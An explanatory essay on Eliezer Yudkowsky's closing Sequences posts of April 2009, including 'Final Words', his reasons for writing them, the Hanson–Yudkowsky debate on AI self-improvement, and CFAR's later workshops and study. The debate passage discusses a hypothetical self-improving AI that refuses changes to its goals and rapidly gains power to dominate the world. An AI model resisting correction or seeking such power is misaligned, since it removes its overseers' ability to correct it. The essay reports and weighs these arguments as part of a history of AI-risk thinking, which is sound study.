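# Yudkowsky's "Final Words" and the end of the daily Less Wrong Sequences, April 2009

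## Why an AI researcher wrote daily essays on rationality, 2007 to early 2009

The Sequences are linked essays on reasoning, science, ethics and artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky published online between 2006 and 2009. From August 2007 he posted one almost every day. He ended the run on 27 April 2009 with a short story, "Final Words", and a separate farewell notice, "The End (of Sequences)", in which he left further work to his readers. Many of the essays teach trainable skills of forming true beliefs and acting well on them, which he called the art of rationality. Yudkowsky's own job, however, was to work on the risk from artificial intelligence, and he wrote the essays partly as an indirect way of getting help with it.

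Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that he co-founded in 2000 and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He explained the name in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had used "singularity" for the point past which he could no longer imagine the future, because minds smarter than ours would be shaping it. Yudkowsky cared most about one route to that point, the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good had described, in which a machine better than people at designing machines builds a better one, which then builds one that is better still.

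In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled that he had at first believed that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, the resulting intelligence would be too smart to go wrong. After he gave up that belief, he faced the problem of how to build a self-improving AI whose goals are reliably good for people, which he called Friendly AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes the theory of Friendly AI as the means to the end of Friendliness.

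Most of the Sequences first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog Yudkowsky shared with Hanson. According to Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*, the blog usually covered psychology, economics, statistics, probability and "even a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then". In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, Less Wrong, where readers could also post essays and vote on them.

### Rationalists first, recruits second

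On 9 February 2009, with Less Wrong nearly ready, Yudkowsky told his readers why an AI researcher had spent so long writing about their thinking habits. He had tried for years to launch a movement directly around the Singularity, and it "just wasn't getting traction". He decided instead to first produce rationalists, people who could "shut up and multiply" (do the arithmetic on harms and benefits even when the result goes against their feelings), and then try to recruit some of them. He said he had to be willing to let the rest go.

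The same post traces the prerequisites for a Friendly AI backwards from the last step, when somebody presses the button to run it. Nobody should press it until programmers have finished coding and teaching the system, which they cannot do until the theory exists. Developing the theory requires recruiting theorists. Before that can happen, mathematically able people must have absorbed "on a deep gut level" what he called cognitive naturalism, roughly the view that minds are physical systems and work by ordinary causes. Paying such specialists also requires a regular flow of money. For that the project needs public traction, which may mean handing out flyers.

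The essays contributed through outreach to people who might do the research or fund it. A gifted mathematician who half-believes that minds run on something ineffable will not see an AI's goals as a mathematical problem. Donors will not fund the work if they cannot feel the difference between a large number and an enormous one.

One reader objected that this was the waterfall model of software development, in which each stage must finish before the next begins, and that working out the theory first meant swapping a hard problem for an easy one. Yudkowsky answered that plenty of researchers had already tried writing code to see what happened, without producing human-level intelligence. He added that methods that suit a web start-up may not suit a machine that begins dumber than its makers and ends up smarter. The reader replied that the failure of hacking did not show that its opposite would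 succeed, which seems fair.

When Yudkowsky explained what was wrong with the donors, he usually began with scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a good deed at about the same amount however many it helps. The standard example, which he retold in the Sequences, is a survey about dead birds. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues gave questionnaires to shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls for *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992). The shoppers read about migrating waterfowl that die after landing in open ponds of waste oil in the south-western United States, and about a possible rule requiring the owners to cover the ponds with wire netting. They then wrote down the most their household would pay each year, through higher prices, for the covers. Three separate groups each read one version of the text, and the versions differed only in their numbers.

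| Birds saved each year | Usable answers | Mean offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

Increasing the number of birds a hundredfold raised the mean by eight dollars and left the median unchanged. Two statistical tests on the raw answers showed no difference between the groups.

The study is weaker than its fame suggests. Exxon paid for it after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, with litigation over damages in mind, and had an obvious interest in showing that such surveys cannot be trusted. Desvousges and colleagues also excluded 29 per cent of the responses, mostly because people gave no number or wrote zero in protest. The questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the region's birds: "much less than 1 percent" in the first version, "less than 1 percent" in the second and "about 2 percent" in the third.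 Anyone judging by those shares would have seen a small loss in every version. In a foreword to the 2010 edition, Kevin Boyle, a member of the original team, noted that people in markets compare alternatives, while these respondents saw only one. A later experiment that showed the options side by side found more sensitivity to scale.

That last qualification helps Yudkowsky's plan more than it hurts it. If people respond to numbers when they see them side by side, teaching might reduce the failing. The failing mattered to him because the case for AI research rested heavily on the size of the stakes and included very little that was vivid. A couple of years later, he told an interviewer that saving the world through AI research could not compete with a "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" until the audience knew about things like scope insensitivity.

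### The argument the readers were meant to follow

Recruits would also need something to read about AI itself. Yudkowsky told the same interviewer that he had started with the basics because people needed them to follow the advanced arguments, which took up more and more of the blog through 2008. (In February 2009 he admitted a less strategic motive, which was to finally say things that had been building up in his head for years.) On 11 December 2008 he condensed the advanced arguments into a list of his positions, *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), deliberately without defending them. The two most relevant here are that human values are very hard to specify and that a self-improving AI might gain power quickly.

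Yudkowsky held that no English sentence like "make people happy" can describe what a Friendly AI should want. A person who hears that sentence unconsciously adds the conditions it leaves out, such as not drugging people into bliss, not lying to them, and not replacing them with simpler creatures that are easier to please. A machine can't add these conditions unless somebody gives it the means to. He also didn't think testing could guarantee that a machine had acquired the right values. In a post of 7 February 2009, he argued that losing just one dimension of human value could destroy nearly everything people would want from the future.

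He therefore expected that, by default, researchers with shallow insight would build an unFriendly AI. It would improve itself haphazardly, and its values might drift as it did so. Eventually it would become able to rewrite itself without changing its goals, and whatever values it had by then would stay fixed. He later explained this with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he currently does not want people to die. An AI that can foresee how a change would affect its goals has the same reason to refuse the change.

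Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the machine work out what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection, so far as those wants cohere, and act on that rather than on its programmers' own ideals. Hanson was unpersuaded. In the comments under *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that "even very meta loves are loves", meaning that a taste for the output of some elaborate fair procedure is still one man's taste, and that many people would see an attempt to put an AI in charge on that basis as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who cuts a pie into equal shares is not morally equivalent to someone who grabs the whole pie, even though both are acting on what they value. This answers the charge of selfishness well enough, but not Hanson's other point, that nobody had asked the people who would have to live under the arrangement.

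The two men argued for weeks about how fast an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky claimed that an AI past a certain point can improve the abilities it uses to improve itself, so that each gain makes the next one easier, until it reaches the limits of its hardware. He expected this to look fast to humans. A processor running at two billion cycles a second gets through about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century, so the range from "sudden" to "slow" covers only four powers of ten on the machine's scale, and he saw no reason for the process to keep to a human pace. He said his argument would still hold if the process took two years instead of a week.

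Hanson began by asking his readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools, uses them to improve one another, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over the world. He said Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. He led a skilled team that worked on this, and in 1968 he showed an audience of professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed some key idea.

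By 10 December Hanson was complaining that there was not much of a core argument to return to. He understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that a single AI would grow from unimportance to world domination in about a week, which Hanson put at more than twenty orders of magnitude in capability. He thought few AI researchers or growth economists would estimate anything like it. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would take some years to reach the critical point, then grow by two to six orders of magnitude to get as far as nanotechnology, and by more after that. Hanson also objected that a model with two things that speed each other up, and nothing that slows them down, such as diminishing returns, will predict infinite growth, which almost never happens in real economies.

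The crux of Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement, as far as they ever isolated one, was whether intelligence comes mostly from a few deep insights into design or mostly from a large amount of accumulated content. If insights matter most, a small team or a single machine might find them and pull away from everyone else, but if content matters most, that team or machine would have to keep trading with the rest of the world. Yudkowsky pointed to the human brain, which evolution threw together with many visible flaws, and guessed that correcting the waste would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

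Hanson had the better argument in that 2008 exchange. The brain's flaws show that there is room for improvement above the human level, but not how easily a human or machine could achieve it. In the 2011 debate, however, Hanson granted that Yudkowsky had "a chance he's right", though he thought the chance was small. He also agreed that somebody ought to be working on it and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. This was nearly all Yudkowsky needed for recruiting, since multiplying a small chance by a very large stake was the habit he was trying to teach in his essays.

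### Why he kept AI off the new site

Even so, Less Wrong opened with a ban on discussing AI. In the post of 9 February, Yudkowsky announced a two-month moratorium, at his own request, on Friendly AI and everything else to do with the Singularity. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, the moratorium ran until the end of April 2009, and members took to writing about "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

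Some of his reasons were practical. He had talked about AI too much, and a site meant for a general audience could die by becoming too narrow. He also thought that AI, like quantum mechanics or consciousness, tends to make people go slightly mad even where there is truth behind it. But he dwelt most on motivation, and he had laid out the chain of prerequisites to make this point. In theory, someone who hands out flyers for rationality has one more reason to do so if they think the flyers might also help a Friendly AI project. In practice, he found that the thought of building the AI made all the preliminary work seem dull. Research also gives outsiders very little to do. He cited the lawyer who serves an hour in a soup kitchen when an hour's fees would pay five people to serve. The lawyer's hour is inefficient, but it keeps the lawyer involved and more likely to donate later. A campaign for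 rationality could offer similar work, such as letters to editors, classes and campus events, so long as AI did not "suck out the life and motivation".

He concluded from this that anything done with an ulterior motive has to be done "with a pure heart". Someone who writes about rationality to recruit for a cause must still meet the subject's own standards, or both the writing and the recruiting will fail. He had already tried to follow this rule in an earlier essay, where he argued that rationalists need "something to protect" that they care about more than their own methods, and deliberately left out what his was. He waited until 7 February 2009 to say that it was the chance of a future that human beings would find worth having. It was not AI ("a thousand times no"), though Friendly AI was the means of securing that future.

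A reader objected that nobody can maximise two things at once, so the essays must serve either rationality or the cause. Yudkowsky replied briefly that people are not perfect reasoners, so pursuing a goal directly can be a poor way to reach it. That is plausible, and his failed attempt to build a movement directly is some evidence for it, although the only account of that failure is his own and he gave no figures. He cannot fairly be accused of hiding the motive, since he published it on a popular blog before Less Wrong opened, but a newcomer to the site that March would have had to look for it.

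In March he extended the rule to everybody else. He wrote that many causes gain when people reason better, and gave as examples atheism, marijuana legalisation and his own institute, which he was still forbidden to name and called an unusually extreme case. Each cause could teach some general rationality without claiming to be the most important one, and accept that many of the people it taught would support something else, since "You can't capture all the value you create". He thought causes would lose less support this way than it seemed, because people do not give from a single fixed pot, and hearing about one more good cause may raise the total they are willing to give. He was less tolerant of a project to find homes for stray puppies, which he suggested was probably best seen as exploiting a bug in human psychology, and several readers who liked dogs objected.

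Less Wrong's ban on discussing AI ended three days after the daily essays did. Yudkowsky therefore wrote all of his last sequence, *The Craft and the Community*, while the ban was in force. The sequence is about how to build a teachable art of rationality and a group to practise it.

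## The closing posts of April 2009

On 26 April 2009, the day before the daily essays stopped, Yudkowsky published *The Craft and the Community*, a post-by-post summary of his last sequence. He called it "a list of action items and warnings" for anyone who might later take up the work. He had not done most of the items himself and was leaving them to others.

### An art that somebody could test

In his first blog post, Yudkowsky had asked why there are schools of martial arts but no "rationality dojos". He returned to the question in *A Sense That More Is Possible*. His main answer was that people did not expect an art of rationality to exist. They treated rationality as a hobby or a way of talking at parties, so they saw nothing wrong when self-described rationalists were no more capable than anyone else. He also thought it was hard to tell whether rationality training had worked, whereas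 martial arts students can tell when they have hit someone and rival schools can fight to see which is better. He added that rationalists were bad at working in groups.

Yudkowsky had long, expensive training in mind. Researchers who studied how to correct biases tended to have students practise for an hour and then test them two weeks later. He suggested a three-month summer programme in two versions, with half the students in each, and a survey of everybody five years later. He counted himself among the untrained, with one strong skill, untangling confused questions, and "a mere casual street-fighter's grasp" of the rest.

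He expected the quality of the tests to decide how far the art could go. He warned that without good tests, teachers would gain prestige by founding new schools rather than by being visibly good at anything, as he thought had happened in psychotherapy. In *3 Levels of Rationality Verification* he sorted tests by their use. A reputational test shows that a teacher is not a complete fraud. A martial arts master passes one by fighting the masters of other schools and not losing too often, although this doesn't show which parts of the teaching work.

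To find that out, researchers need an experimental test, which they can give to a hundred students of one method and a hundred of another. Yudkowsky's example was asking people to rate their happiness from one to ten. A single answer may mean little, but the average of a hundred is useful. An organisational test also has to work when people have a reason to cheat. The happiness question would fail, because anyone applying for a job reserved for happy people would answer "ten". His examples at this level were all imperfect. Students might score well on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, by studying only for the exam. A hedge fund can post high returns by selling what amounts to insurance against a falling market, but those returns last only until the market falls.

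Yudkowsky had no test of rationality to offer at any of these levels, so he asked his readers to invent some and told them that stupid ideas were welcome. One reader proposed a multiple-choice quiz of nonsense questions, such as how green the smell of bacon is, which would score students by how closely their answers matched those of a panel of highly rational people. A more practical suggestion was for respected members to slip persuasive falsehoods into their writing and for readers to earn points for catching them. Somebody objected that these members already said plenty of controversial things in earnest. A reader who caught a real mistake would lose points whenever its author refused to recognize it. Many tests of reasoning have the same problem, since somebody has to decide what the right answer was.

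### Groups, taskforces and downvotes

Yudkowsky had seen how badly rationalists could work together. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* he compared two fundraising appeals. At his childhood synagogue, the rabbi and the treasurer explained the costs and the members called out pledges from their seats. Yudkowsky ran the other appeal himself, by e-mail, for a nonprofit he could not name because of the site's ban. People gave, and some sent notes saying that the appeal had finally prompted them to act, but none of them told the mailing lists. Those who posted there explained why they would not donate, or suggested other possible funders without offering to contact them. Each donor saw only objections and could not know that anyone else had given.

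He blamed a culture in which people show their intelligence by objecting. He wanted rationalists to practise agreeing as well as disagreeing, perhaps with a day when everyone wore a uniform and applauded the speaker. His evidence that this culture was to blame is thin. His donors may have stayed silent because they were reading e-mail from people they might never have met, whereas the synagogue's members were sitting among their neighbours.

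Yudkowsky also valued meeting in person. In *Church vs. Taskforce* he guessed that if religion suddenly disappeared, the loss of other churchgoers' company would leave the largest gap. Because churches officially exist for another purpose, he doubted that early Sunday mornings, formal clothes and a weekly sermon were the best way to provide that company. He proposed local "taskforces", communities formed around useful work that would make a point of welcoming people who had just moved to town. A big city might have enough Linux programmers for their own taskforce, but in a smaller city a taskforce might have to bring together fifteen rationalists with different projects.

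Yudkowsky admitted that he probably did not understand church communities very well. One reader suspected that churches work because they are supposed to be for everybody, which gives them a rough balance of men and women and a place for people whom other groups would reject. Another had stopped arguing with relatives about religion after seeing how much their church supported them, including when a brother developed schizophrenia. A taskforce that chose its members for their usefulness would find it hard to offer either that openness or that support.

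Yudkowsky made his request about Less Wrong itself on 21 April, in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*. He argued that online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. A foolish person arrives, other people feel obliged to reply, and the members with the best alternatives leave first. The rest hesitate to remove the fool because they consider censorship a sin. He thought they had learned this in universities, which can be tolerant because admission costs thousands of dollars. He had watched rationalist groups die because they trusted their moderators too little.

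Readers moderated Less Wrong through karma, the score that members give posts and comments by voting them up or down. Some readers might worry that they were downvoting a comment only because they disagreed with it. Yudkowsky told them he would bet that at least nine times out of ten the comment really was bad, but he gave no figures to support this.

### What was still missing

*Go Forth and Create the Art!*, posted on 23 April, lists what Yudkowsky had left undone. The gaps he felt most keenly were akrasia (the weakness of will that stops people from doing what they have decided is best) and group coordination. He had written more about epistemic rationality, the skill of believing what is true, than about instrumental rationality, the skill of achieving one's goals. He had also not worked out how to teach rationality, train people in it or verify the results.

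Yudkowsky hoped he had at least got people past the beginning of the art of rationality. He wrote that those who start thinking about how to think usually go wrong at once and "invent Freudian psychoanalysis. Or a new religion." He thought his essays might give readers enough practice at spotting fake explanations to avoid this, and then to develop the rest of the art themselves.

Yudkowsky warned his readers not to get all their rationality from one author. As far as he knew, only cults draw their strength from a single person, and no true science does. The advice was awkward for some readers, one of whom estimated a few days later that he had probably read more words by Yudkowsky than by any other non-fiction writer. Yudkowsky also suspected that people would develop new parts of the art while trying to do something else that mattered to them, rather than by sitting down to think about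 akrasia. He had made a similar point two weeks earlier, when he wrote that students of rationality must at some stage leave the dojo and test their skills in the world, and his readers had roundly rejected it. This time he suggested "leave the house", allowed that he might be wrong, and asked people to "radio back" what they learned.

One reader answered that Yudkowsky was expecting too much of people who were "mostly computer programmers who are looking for something else to read". Yudkowsky accepted that not everybody could be his audience for everything, and suggested that they give some of their hours to the people who were. JulianMorrison warned that Less Wrong could become "rationalist-porn for daydreamers", and turned his remedy into a separate post, *Fix it and tell us what you did*. He asked readers to find an irrational habit that was holding them back, privately decide to fix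 it, set a short deadline, and report what happened whether or not it had worked.

A commenter pointed out that people who made private promises could fail without anyone knowing, and suggested that they register their attempts in advance, as medical researchers do with trials. Another wanted them to define success before they started. A journalist who often wrote for *Wired* had been discussing a story on "rationality as a martial art" with the magazine's editors. The editors wanted the story only if it was about real tools, not about people confirming their identity as rationalists. One member readily admitted that he only wanted the site for daydreaming. Another counted 26 upvotes on the proposal and wondered whether anybody would carry it out.

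Yudkowsky had conceded something similar in his summary of 26 April, where he wrote that a whole series on craft and community had pushed people towards conversation about conversation and had made their present accomplishments look small compared with grander dreams.

### "Final Words"

Yudkowsky published both closing posts on 27 April, about five minutes apart. *Final Words* is the last of his stories about the beisutsukai, an order of masters of Bayesian reasoning, the practice of revising beliefs by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. The story contains nothing about artificial intelligence or Less Wrong.

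In "Final Words," five students wait at dawn on top of Mount Mirror for their teacher, Jeffreyssai. They think they have learned nearly all of the masters' knowledge that they were aware of, and three of them expect to hear the real secrets next. Jeffreyssai tells them that nothing comes next and that their training is finished. He has never known how to create masters. He says, "Go forth, then, and fail," knowing that they are not ready, that they did not hear what he meant, and that they will hurt themselves with what he taught them.

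A student called Yin asks Jeffreyssai why he taught them anything. Another student, Brennan, answers that without teaching they would have no chance at all. Jeffreyssai adds that to become masters, they must use their techniques on real challenges until the techniques break. Nobody can stage this failure, because it has to surprise someone who was honestly trying to succeed. People without training who fail this way may decide that they have reached the limits of reason and turn bitter, or they may not even notice that they failed. A trained person is more likely to see what has happened and rebuild the art from what remains. Brennan then asks whether this is the only way to become a master. Jeffreyssai says he doesn't know, but he doubts that anyone can become one by staying in the monastery.

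Yudkowsky had suggested much the same thing in his own voice four days earlier, when he wrote that the next parts of the art might come from a task hard enough to break a person's old understanding. He worried that he was generalising too far from his own history, and a story can't show whether he was. Jeffreyssai also tells the students that when the art seems to fail them, they will have failed the art. A school that blames every failure on its students will never discover that its methods are bad. In *A Sense That More Is Possible*, Yudkowsky had wanted rationalists who saw how ordinary they were to conclude, "We must be doing something wrong." Since Jeffreyssai expects his students to remake the art afterwards, he may only mean that they will use it badly the first time.

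He leaves them with a warning about three flaws. The first is looking slightly harder for errors in arguments whose conclusions they dislike. If they do this, every new kind of error they learn to detect makes them stupider, because it gives them another excuse to reject what they don't want to believe. This warning is in some tension with Yudkowsky's advice six days earlier, when he told readers to worry less about whether they were downvoting a comment just because they disliked its conclusion.

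The second flaw is cleverness, a taste for complicated or elegant but unrealistic plans. The order's enemies know about this weakness and can exploit it. Students who know about it still have it, because they may feel that life would not be worth living if they could never try anything clever.

The third is underconfidence, which feels like modesty to the person who has it. Yudkowsky had written about it a week earlier in *The Sin of Underconfidence*. People who learn about a bias can overcorrect for it, so someone who has read dozens of experiments on human error may come to underrate their own abilities. They then avoid the challenges that would have shown them their mistake. Yudkowsky advised testing one's abilities instead of arguing about them. While once practising for a maths test, he found his scores falling, then noticed that he was pencilling in correct answers and erasing them.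 When he trusted his instincts, his scores rose above their starting level.

Jeffreyssai adds that an underconfident person may lose momentum, and this is what happens to Brennan. He strides down the mountain in case anyone is watching, then leaves the path and sags against a tree. He had first sought power to keep something in his past from happening again, and he had expected his training to tell him what to do with his life. Now he suspects he has only been playing the part of an ambitious young man. He can think of things that make him happy, but nothing he really wants.

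He then asks himself why, if he passionately wanted something, he wouldn't know what it was. Either he has never encountered or imagined it, or he has a reason not to admit it. He laughs when he realizes that he knows exactly what he wants. He had not let himself think of it because he would also have had to see how difficult it was. He decides that chasing something nearly impossible would make his life hard but not sad, and sets off to hatch a plot.

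On the way he realises that Jeffreyssai already knew. The teacher had said that one of the five seemed likely to come back, and according to a proverb, anyone who leaves Mount Mirror seeking the impossible will return, though not necessarily having succeeded. According to another proverb, asking how a master knows a thing is futile. Brennan decides that this one is stupid and walks on, trying to work out how Jeffreyssai knew.

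Yudkowsky never reveals what Brennan wants, what happened in his past, or whether he succeeds. One reader guessed that Brennan wanted to find a better way to train masters. Another offered to bet ten points of karma against one that Yudkowsky had imagined something else, and Yudkowsky ruled that the bettor had won, since such a wish would be far out of character. He said he did have a particular desire in mind, but that his opinion had no special authority because the desire wasn't in the story. A third reader envied Brennan for living in a world that presumably had no existential risks. Someone replied that Brennan's goal might itself be an existential risk, like the technology Yudkowsky was aiming for, which the story neither suggests nor rules out.

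Readers also disagreed about whether Brennan's method would work for anybody else. One wrote that it would be the most useful technique ever if it did, but "Wanting to want doesn't make me want." Someone replied that Brennan notices a desire he already has and does not create a new one. Somebody else thought the real complaint was about akrasia, since people can know what they want most and still feel other desires more strongly. Akrasia was one of the gaps that Yudkowsky had just admitted to.

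In 2013, members of the site were reposting the Sequences one at a time for discussion, and they reached "Final Words" on 13 May. One reader had tried to get through it every few months and still couldn't tell whether it was written for initiates or was mostly fluff. Others replied that it might help people who were confused about their own values, but that readers tend to find their own beliefs in such a text. One commenter noted that people valued the story highly without agreeing on what it meant. The complaint that its meaning is unclear is fair for Brennan's half of the story, but Jeffreyssai's half is much more explicit, and a good deal of it matches what Yudkowsky wrote under his own name that April.

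The 2015 book of the Sequences, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, places "Final Words" differently. The story closes "Challenging the Difficult", a sequence in the book's last part, *Becoming Stronger*, and comes straight after the essay "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!". The next sequence, "The Craft and the Community", ends with "Go Forth and Create the Art!", and the book omits the farewell notice. Readers in April 2009 could easily take Jeffreyssai's goodbye for Yudkowsky's, but in the book Brennan's decision to attempt something that looks impossible is more prominent. An online *Rationality Reading Group* (2016), which worked through the book in order, summarised the story only as the conclusion of the beisutsukai series.

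### "The End (of Sequences)"

Yudkowsky made the handover explicit in the notice. He wrote that choosing between good causes depends partly on who could take your place, and that he was easier to replace on Less Wrong than elsewhere. His work there would still need a replacement, which might be one person, many people or a karma system. If the community was going to last, it had to "set itself up to run without me".

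Yudkowsky wrote that the site formally depended on him for only one more thing, choosing which posts to promote. He mostly followed readers' votes, with a lower bar for posts he thought were good, and he planned to start handing this job to co-editors soon. He also planned to cut his own posting to at most one essay a week, and eventually to stop building rationalism altogether and work only on his "other task".

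He was also burned out on writing. He intended to take a short holiday, spend the summer studying mathematics and working, and then return to producing a book. He was no longer sure the old posts were worth turning into small books, since a wiki might serve much of the same purpose. He invited readers who worked at hedge funds to hire him as a speaker before a successful book raised his speaking fee. If the book did succeed, he might "vanish entirely off the face of the Earth". He called this the best outcome, because he would be free to specialise.

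Yudkowsky told his readers that he had wagered the 21 months on their "active response", not their "passive possession of truth". Even a link in a signature would count, and so would help for other causes. He named cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), Seasteading (building new communities at sea), the Methuselah Foundation, which supports research on ageing, and GiveWell, which evaluates charities. People in those movements might then hear about rationality, read further, and eventually give professional help to the Singularity Institute. He admitted that in his calculations he had gambled only on the help that would reach his own cause. He had lost the wager on any reader who felt no urge to do anything in particular.

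He advised anyone who intended to help a cause to start immediately, even with a small amount. In his experience, people who gave one year gave again the next, but those who planned to give the following year were still only planning to when it came.

He was also nervous about readers who would act on his ideas. He wrote that any idea that can produce great enthusiasm is dangerous, and he feared that he would turn away and then find that someone had "gotten it all wrong". He compared the warnings in his last sequence to a blocking stone or two in the game of Go. The warnings could protect only against the mistakes he had thought of.

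Most of the first replies were thanks. One reader had planned only to say "thank you" but instead gave $30 to the Singularity Institute and posted a link so that others would have fewer excuses not to donate. Another considered donating from the next paycheck. A reader looking for a group in Chicago offered amateur labour and was invited to write in about possible summer internships in the Bay Area. A few people asked for the book. One commenter was relieved that Yudkowsky was returning to his main job but asked why he had thought the detour so important.

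These replies are weak evidence of how the gamble was going, because Yudkowsky had asked people not to post about how he had lost the gamble with them. In March he had complained that only the objectors spoke up when he asked for money, whereas this request made it likely that mostly supporters would reply.

One newcomer was less sentimental than the rest. This reader felt loyal to Less Wrong rather than to Yudkowsky, valued him for what he had already written, and took that loyalty as some small evidence that he had managed to replace himself. But the reader worried about being a "bad spark", someone who would eagerly take up the ideas and get them all wrong, and said that the others should vote the newcomer down in that case.

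## What became of the art and the community

Less Wrong's readers began arguing about whether the art worked before Yudkowsky had finished writing about it. On 9 April 2009 Scott Alexander, one of the site's early contributors, asked in *Extreme Rationality* what practical benefits anybody had gained from the techniques taught on Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong that went beyond the ordinary good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He meant benefits like money, status and scientific discoveries, and did not count clearer thinking, although he had gained plenty of that himself.

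Alexander found very little evidence that the techniques had helped people. Another member had started a thread asking what the techniques had done for people, and only a handful replied, mostly with nothing very practical. Earlier movements were no more encouraging. Alfred Korzybski had taught people to purge confusions from their minds, but the only follower Alexander knew of who had built a fortune on the idea was L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology.

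Alexander thought that people were held back mainly by a lack of willpower, and that better decisions are no use to someone who doesn't carry them out. He also thought that most people already reason well enough by feel about practical matters such as business, and compared them to pool players, whose shots would not improve if they studied calculus. He guessed that the correlation between the training and success in life was closer to 0.1 than to 1. At a correlation of 0.1, someone one standard deviation above average in training would typically be only a tenth of a standard deviation above average in success, at about the 54th percentile.

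For a few days he noted each conscious decision he made and whether the techniques had a serious chance of changing it. They almost never did, and when he did use them he often failed to act on the result. (He had decided that he ought to be studying, and wrote the post instead.)

In reply, Yudkowsky conceded most of the point. He said he had developed his techniques for work on AI, not for everyday life, and that readers were seeing the "backwash" of that work. Anyone working on a similar problem, he said, would find many more of the essays useful. Alexander answered that this made Yudkowsky a poor test case, since designing a mind is an unusual job in which philosophical clarity has practical uses. Doctors, he said, already had more good decision-making methods than most of them used. When someone objected that the inventors of those methods were advanced rationalists themselves, Alexander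 admitted that he had set the standard too high. He eventually guessed that a course in statistics and common biases could improve performance in some fields by 10 to 20 per cent, with quickly shrinking benefits after the first year.

One commenter thought it was a mistake to look for the benefits of the art among the very successful. If people could get rich only by winning a lottery, every rich person would have made a bad bet, even though those who refused to play would do better on average. A fair test would therefore compare the art's ordinary students with similar people who had never heard of it.

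### Theory and practice

In 2012 a new nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), began teaching such skills at workshops lasting about four days. To make a "trigger-action plan", participants chose a cue they were sure to meet and decided in advance how to respond. In "goal factoring", they listed the aims behind something they did and looked for better ways to achieve each one. Instructors also told people to set a timer for five minutes and spend the time actually trying to solve a problem.

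In the preface to the 2015 book of the Sequences, Yudkowsky listed five huge mistakes he had made in writing them. The largest was not realising that the hard part of learning his way of thinking was working out how to practise it, rather than knowing the theory. Another was choosing grand, abstract problems as examples, because people find it harder to practise on things far from their own lives. The other three were writing too much about belief and too little about action, organising the posts badly, and being openly contemptuous of ideas he thought stupid. He said that CFAR was now repairing the largest mistake. He still thought the essays had helped a surprising number of people, though not reliably.

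CFAR tried to measure its results, first with a small randomised trial in 2012 and then by following a larger group without randomisation. For *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys, a research associate at CFAR, surveyed 196 people shortly before they attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. He surveyed them again about a year later, and 135 replied. The table gives some of the changes, measured in standard deviations. An increase of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the original group to about its 62nd percentile.

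| Measure | Improvement after about a year |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 |
| How often people found a technique that helped them | 0.34 |
| Feeling less "stuck" in life | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Confidence in meeting challenges | 0.16 |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 |
| Belief that people can change | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Openness to experience | 0.01 (not significant) |

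The largest improvement was on a question CFAR had written itself, about whether people's emotions mostly helped or hindered them in pursuing their goals. Income and hours worked did not change.

The result on techniques is the most interesting for Yudkowsky's diagnosis. Participants heard about new techniques no more often than before, but they tried one every 22 days instead of every 30, and 39 per cent of those worked for them, up from 31 per cent. If they remembered accurately, they had improved at practice without learning more theory.

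The study can't show that the workshops caused any of this. Keys had no control group, because he would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year. The participants were 27 on average, an age at which many people are settling into their work anyway, and some may have signed up at a low point and then recovered. Keys raised both possibilities. The course and the follow-up were also much shorter than those Yudkowsky had imagined in 2009.

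Keys also included a few direct tests of reasoning. In one, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but people have to consider both cases to see it. Thirty-four per cent of those asked before the workshop answered correctly, compared with 43 per cent of those asked afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a 2012 survey of Less Wrong members, 46 per cent got it right. Keys could not detect three other biases in his sample, so his tests of them were useless. CFAR therefore had some evidence that its alumni were happier and tried more things, but almost none that they reasoned better, which was the purpose of the art.

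In 2016 CFAR turned towards AI safety, which brought it closer to the original purpose of the essays, but it still runs workshops. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, posted by Davis_Kingsley and pregreene on 3 December 2026, announced one for the following March, with most of the classic techniques and some new material. They hoped it would feel like "a mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists", though Yudkowsky had complained in 2009 about treating rationality as a hobby.

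Yudkowsky may have stopped expecting to pass on all of the art. In December 2025 he published a post about how he stays sane, titled "Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity".

### Whether the members did any better

In 2017 a member of the community published a long essay, *The Craft & The Community: A Post-Mortem & Resurrection*, named after Yudkowsky's last sequence. Its author labelled it "Broad, well-developed speculation". The essay argued that hardly anybody had gone forth and created the art, and that while a few members were exceptional, the median one seemed about as successful as if they had never found the community.

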